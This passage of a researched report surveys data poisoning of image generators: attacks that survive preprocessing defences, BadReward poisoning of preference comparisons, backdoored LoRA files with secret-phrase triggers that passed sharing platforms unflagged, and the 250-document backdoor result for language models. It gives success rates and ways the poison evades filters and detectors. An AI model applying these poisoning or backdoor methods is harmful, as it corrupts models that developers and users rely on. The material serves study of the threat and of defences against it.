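Simple defences worked against the basic attack but not against an attacker who had prepared for them. Wu and colleagues processed each picture before captioning it, then measured how many still received the wrong caption. The prepared attacker optimised the pictures to survive JPEG compression and to match their false captions according to CLIP.

| Processing before captioning | Basic attack | Prepared attacker |
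|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% |

A filter that compared each picture with its new caption removed all the poison from the basic attack while rejecting 5% of the clean pairs. It removed only 6% of the prepared attacker's poison, but this test assumed that the attacker knew exactly which defences the developer used. The pictures optimised against eight encoders had no such preparation, yet 77% of them still received the wrong caption after JPEG compression, and the filter removed only 13%.

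Using several captioning models helps only if the developer chooses between their captions well. Nvidia's SANA generator draws on several models and favours captions that CLIP scores as closer matches to the picture. When Wu and colleagues always chose the best-scoring caption, 99% of the altered pictures got a false caption, because the attacker had optimised for the same score. With the most random selection setting, the rate fell to 38%, but the image generator still failed 60% of the time.

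The strongest defence was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then rebuilds it with a diffusion model. Only 1.7% of the altered pictures then received the wrong caption. But the captions of clean pictures also got worse, and a standard quality threshold would have discarded over a quarter of the training set. Processing 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics processor, so 1.2 billion would take about 1,700 years, or 20 months on a thousand processors. DiffPure dates from 2022. The newer general image models that strip protective perturbations from artworks might preserve more detail, but nobody seems to have tested them against this attack.

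### Poisoned preference data

Developers increasingly finish training image generators on human preferences. People compare two pictures made for the same prompt, and the generator learns to produce more pictures like the ones they prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 models and found that all five with public technical reports since August 2025, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0, use this step, while none of the earlier documented models did.

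One common method first trains a reward model $r$, which scores how good a picture is for a prompt $p$. Its loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x_w$ is the winning picture, $x_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in score to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. The image generator then trains to get high scores. Another method, called DPO, trains the generator directly on the comparisons.

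The paper's attack, BadReward, exploits the comparisons without false ratings. Suppose the attacker wants prompts about fruit to produce strawberries. The attacker submits a good picture of another fruit, altered so that the encoder represents it as strawberries, together with a worse picture. People choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to give strawberries a high score.

The researchers poisoned 2% of about 45,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared in four of their six tests.

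| Prompt topic and planted feature | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, reward model | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| CEO, bald | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Cat, anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |

The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The clean model had drawn no anime-style cats in 256 attempts, and training with a reward model can only reinforce pictures that the generator sometimes produces already.

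The poison was hard to find. Six statistical detectors each caught less than 7% of it when set to flag 1% of the clean comparisons. In a small blind study, people preferred the altered picture in 92% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as odd. But the attacker must be able to submit picture pairs for rating and must know which encoder the developer uses. The paper assumes this access. If a developer's own models generate all the pictures for comparison, an outsider has no obvious way to submit any.

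Preference training can also weaken earlier poison. The researchers taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when prompted for a joker, then trained it on clean preference data with varied joker prompts, and the false association gradually faded. This is one example, and the training focused on the poisoned word, which a developer usually couldn't identify in advance.

As a comparison, the researchers also applied Nightshade to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is newer than any model Nightshade's creators tested. The planted features appeared in 52% to 94% of pictures. However, adding blood to a picture of an accident is easier than making a model generate cats when prompted for dogs, and the paper says the images used in this kind of attack visibly contain the planted feature. The result therefore doesn't show whether faint changes to images can affect the newer encoder enough to change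 what the model generates for a common word.

### Add-on files that people share

Many people customise an image generator by downloading a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$ of size $m\times n$, the file stores two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the program uses

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. The user sets the strength $\alpha$. Such files typically take up 2 to 200 megabytes, and people often merge several and share the result.

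In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) created LoRA files with hidden functions. One added a Nike logo when the prompt mentioned sportswear, and others produced forbidden images in response to a secret phrase. The attacker trains the file, so the attack doesn't require access to anyone else's training data. To make the hidden function last, the researchers repeatedly looked for the small change to the file's weights that would damage the function most, then trained the file so the function would work despite that change.

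The researchers uploaded poisoned files privately to two sharing platforms, Civitai and Liblib, and neither flagged them. On Civitai, the logo appeared in 96% to 100% of test images, depending on which popular LoRA the researchers had copied. It still appeared in at least 94% of images with other base models, and in all images after five successive merges with other files. Merging can weaken the effect, though. In another test, a hidden phishing link appeared in only 29% of images when the harmless file was weighted 1.5 times as heavily as the poisoned one.

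Planting a few images in someone else's LoRA training set seems much less effective. Chen and colleagues found that a LoRA trained on 50 images, 10 of them poisoned with Nightshade, produced the logo 6% of the time, compared with 4% for a clean file. Nightshade isn't designed to add logos, so this is a weak test of the method.

Most versions of PEFTGuard, the best existing detector the researchers could apply, caught every poisoned file. But its 84% accuracy means it also flagged about a third of the clean files. That share rose to at least 44% when the files had hidden functions that were not in its training data. Both platforms acknowledged the researchers' report but announced no plans to fix the problem. The researchers deleted their files, and the paper reports no case of a real attacker using the method.

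### What developers' current practices stop

Filtering makes an attacker's work harder simply by discarding most images. The Mage-Flow team kept about 13% of its raw pairs after filtering, and its final training subset contained about 3% of the raw pairs. If planted images passed at the same rate as the rest, an attacker would have to post about 1,500 to get 200 past the filters, and about 6,700 to get 200 into the final subset. Poisoned images that look good may pass more often. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a filter for image quality removed only 6% of the altered pictures.

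Deduplication stops an attacker who posts the same picture hundreds of times, but Nightshade alters a different photograph each time, so its images look no more alike than ordinary pictures of one subject. Recaptioning corrects false captions on ordinary pictures, but it introduces false ones when the pictures mislead the captioning model. It does little against Nightshade.

Training on licensed collections would avoid expired domains and pictures from unknown websites. An attacker could still contribute pictures to a stock library, but the library would know which account they came from. TRT World reported before Nightshade's release that large AI companies had licensed some of their data but had collected most of it without explicit consent. Nine of the ten documented models in the survey by Wu and colleagues used images from the internet.

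Cleaning the original training images does not protect preference data that is added later. Even cleaning both datasets does not protect someone who adds a poisoned LoRA to the clean model.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 planted documents, a number often cited in public discussion of data poisoning. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form* says that this many documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size, but the experiment only included models of up to 13 billion parameters and only tested their response to a trigger phrase.

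An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a text collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimated that edits timed to be captured before volunteers reversed them could have put malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in one of English Wikipedia's regular snapshots. The estimate does not account for limits on how fast one person can edit.

No equivalent fixed number seems to exist for image generators. The experiments on copyrighted pictures suggested that the share of planted images mattered more than their number. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data. To test this directly, researchers could train generators from scratch on sets of different sizes, each with the same number of planted images for an invented word.

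### How widely people use poisoning tools

Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded millions of times. The University of Chicago reported Nightshade's early popularity in *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). Later that year, Claire Fu of the university's computer science department said Glaze had been downloaded 3.75 million times. A French article, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, reports nearly nine million downloads for the two tools combined.

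Download counts don't show how many altered images people have posted, or how many of those images developers have trained on. Suppose each of Nightshade's first 250,000 downloads led to one poison image in a training set of 600 million. If those images were spread evenly over 1,000 concepts, each concept would have 250, far below the rough estimate of 12,500 for "dragon". If the artists coordinated, they could reach that number for 20 such concepts, but they would also have to agree on what each word should produce instead.

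In 2026, calls to poison training data spread beyond artists. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, reported on ShieldFont, a typeface meant to pollute unauthorised AI training. Much of this effort targets text. Random nonsense may have little effect on image generators, since small shares of randomly swapped captions did them no harm.

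### The unsettled legal position

The law is clearer about developers than about individuals who poison data. According to SoylentNews, the EU's AI Act requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. Individuals who interfere with a model might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer misuse laws, and would probably also breach the AI company's terms of service. The article compares poisoning to civil disobedience, which some philosophers think can be justified against serious injustice even when illegal.

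A court might treat poisoning very differently depending on what the person did. An artist who alters a picture and posts it on their own website never enters anyone else's computer system, and a developer chooses to collect the picture. Someone who submits poisoned pictures to a rating project or uploads a LoRA with a hidden function deceives a particular organisation or its users. SoylentNews cites no ruling on either kind of case.

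### Has poisoning damaged a deployed image generator?

There seems to be no public report of data poisoning damaging a deployed image generator. The most systematic search for an attack on an image dataset is several years old. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. It found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, where the new owner served an advertisement in place of every image. It found none in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

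That search also showed how easily an attack could go unnoticed, because about 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed measurably by April 2022, five months after the dataset's release. None of the changes the researchers inspected appeared malicious. The search covered only downloads from 2021 and 2022, before the release of Nightshade, and it could not detect poison that people posted on their own websites from the start.

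If someone successfully poisoned a common word, users would probably see a new version of the model suddenly fail on that word and closely related ones. "Dog" might start to produce cats or animals with six legs, and "puppy" might also get worse, while "teapot" stayed normal. Average scores can hide such damage, so a tester would have to compare many pictures of the same concept from the old and new versions. If 8 of 100 pictures failed in the old version and 40 of 100 failed in the new one, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

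Other causes could produce a similar failure. The developer might have removed a concept deliberately, changed the captions, trained on too many generated pictures, or added software that rewrites users' prompts. If the model repeatedly drew the same unrelated subject by mistake, that would be stronger evidence of poisoning. Poisoning that biases a model's pictures would be harder to recognise, because a model that draws too many bald CEOs looks much like one that learned an ordinary bias. A backdoor might have no visible effect in ordinary use.

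The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. A developer may notice the damage before release and return to an earlier version of the model without telling anyone. Investigators would usually need to find the altered images in the training data to confirm poisoning, and few developers of commercial models let outsiders inspect that data.
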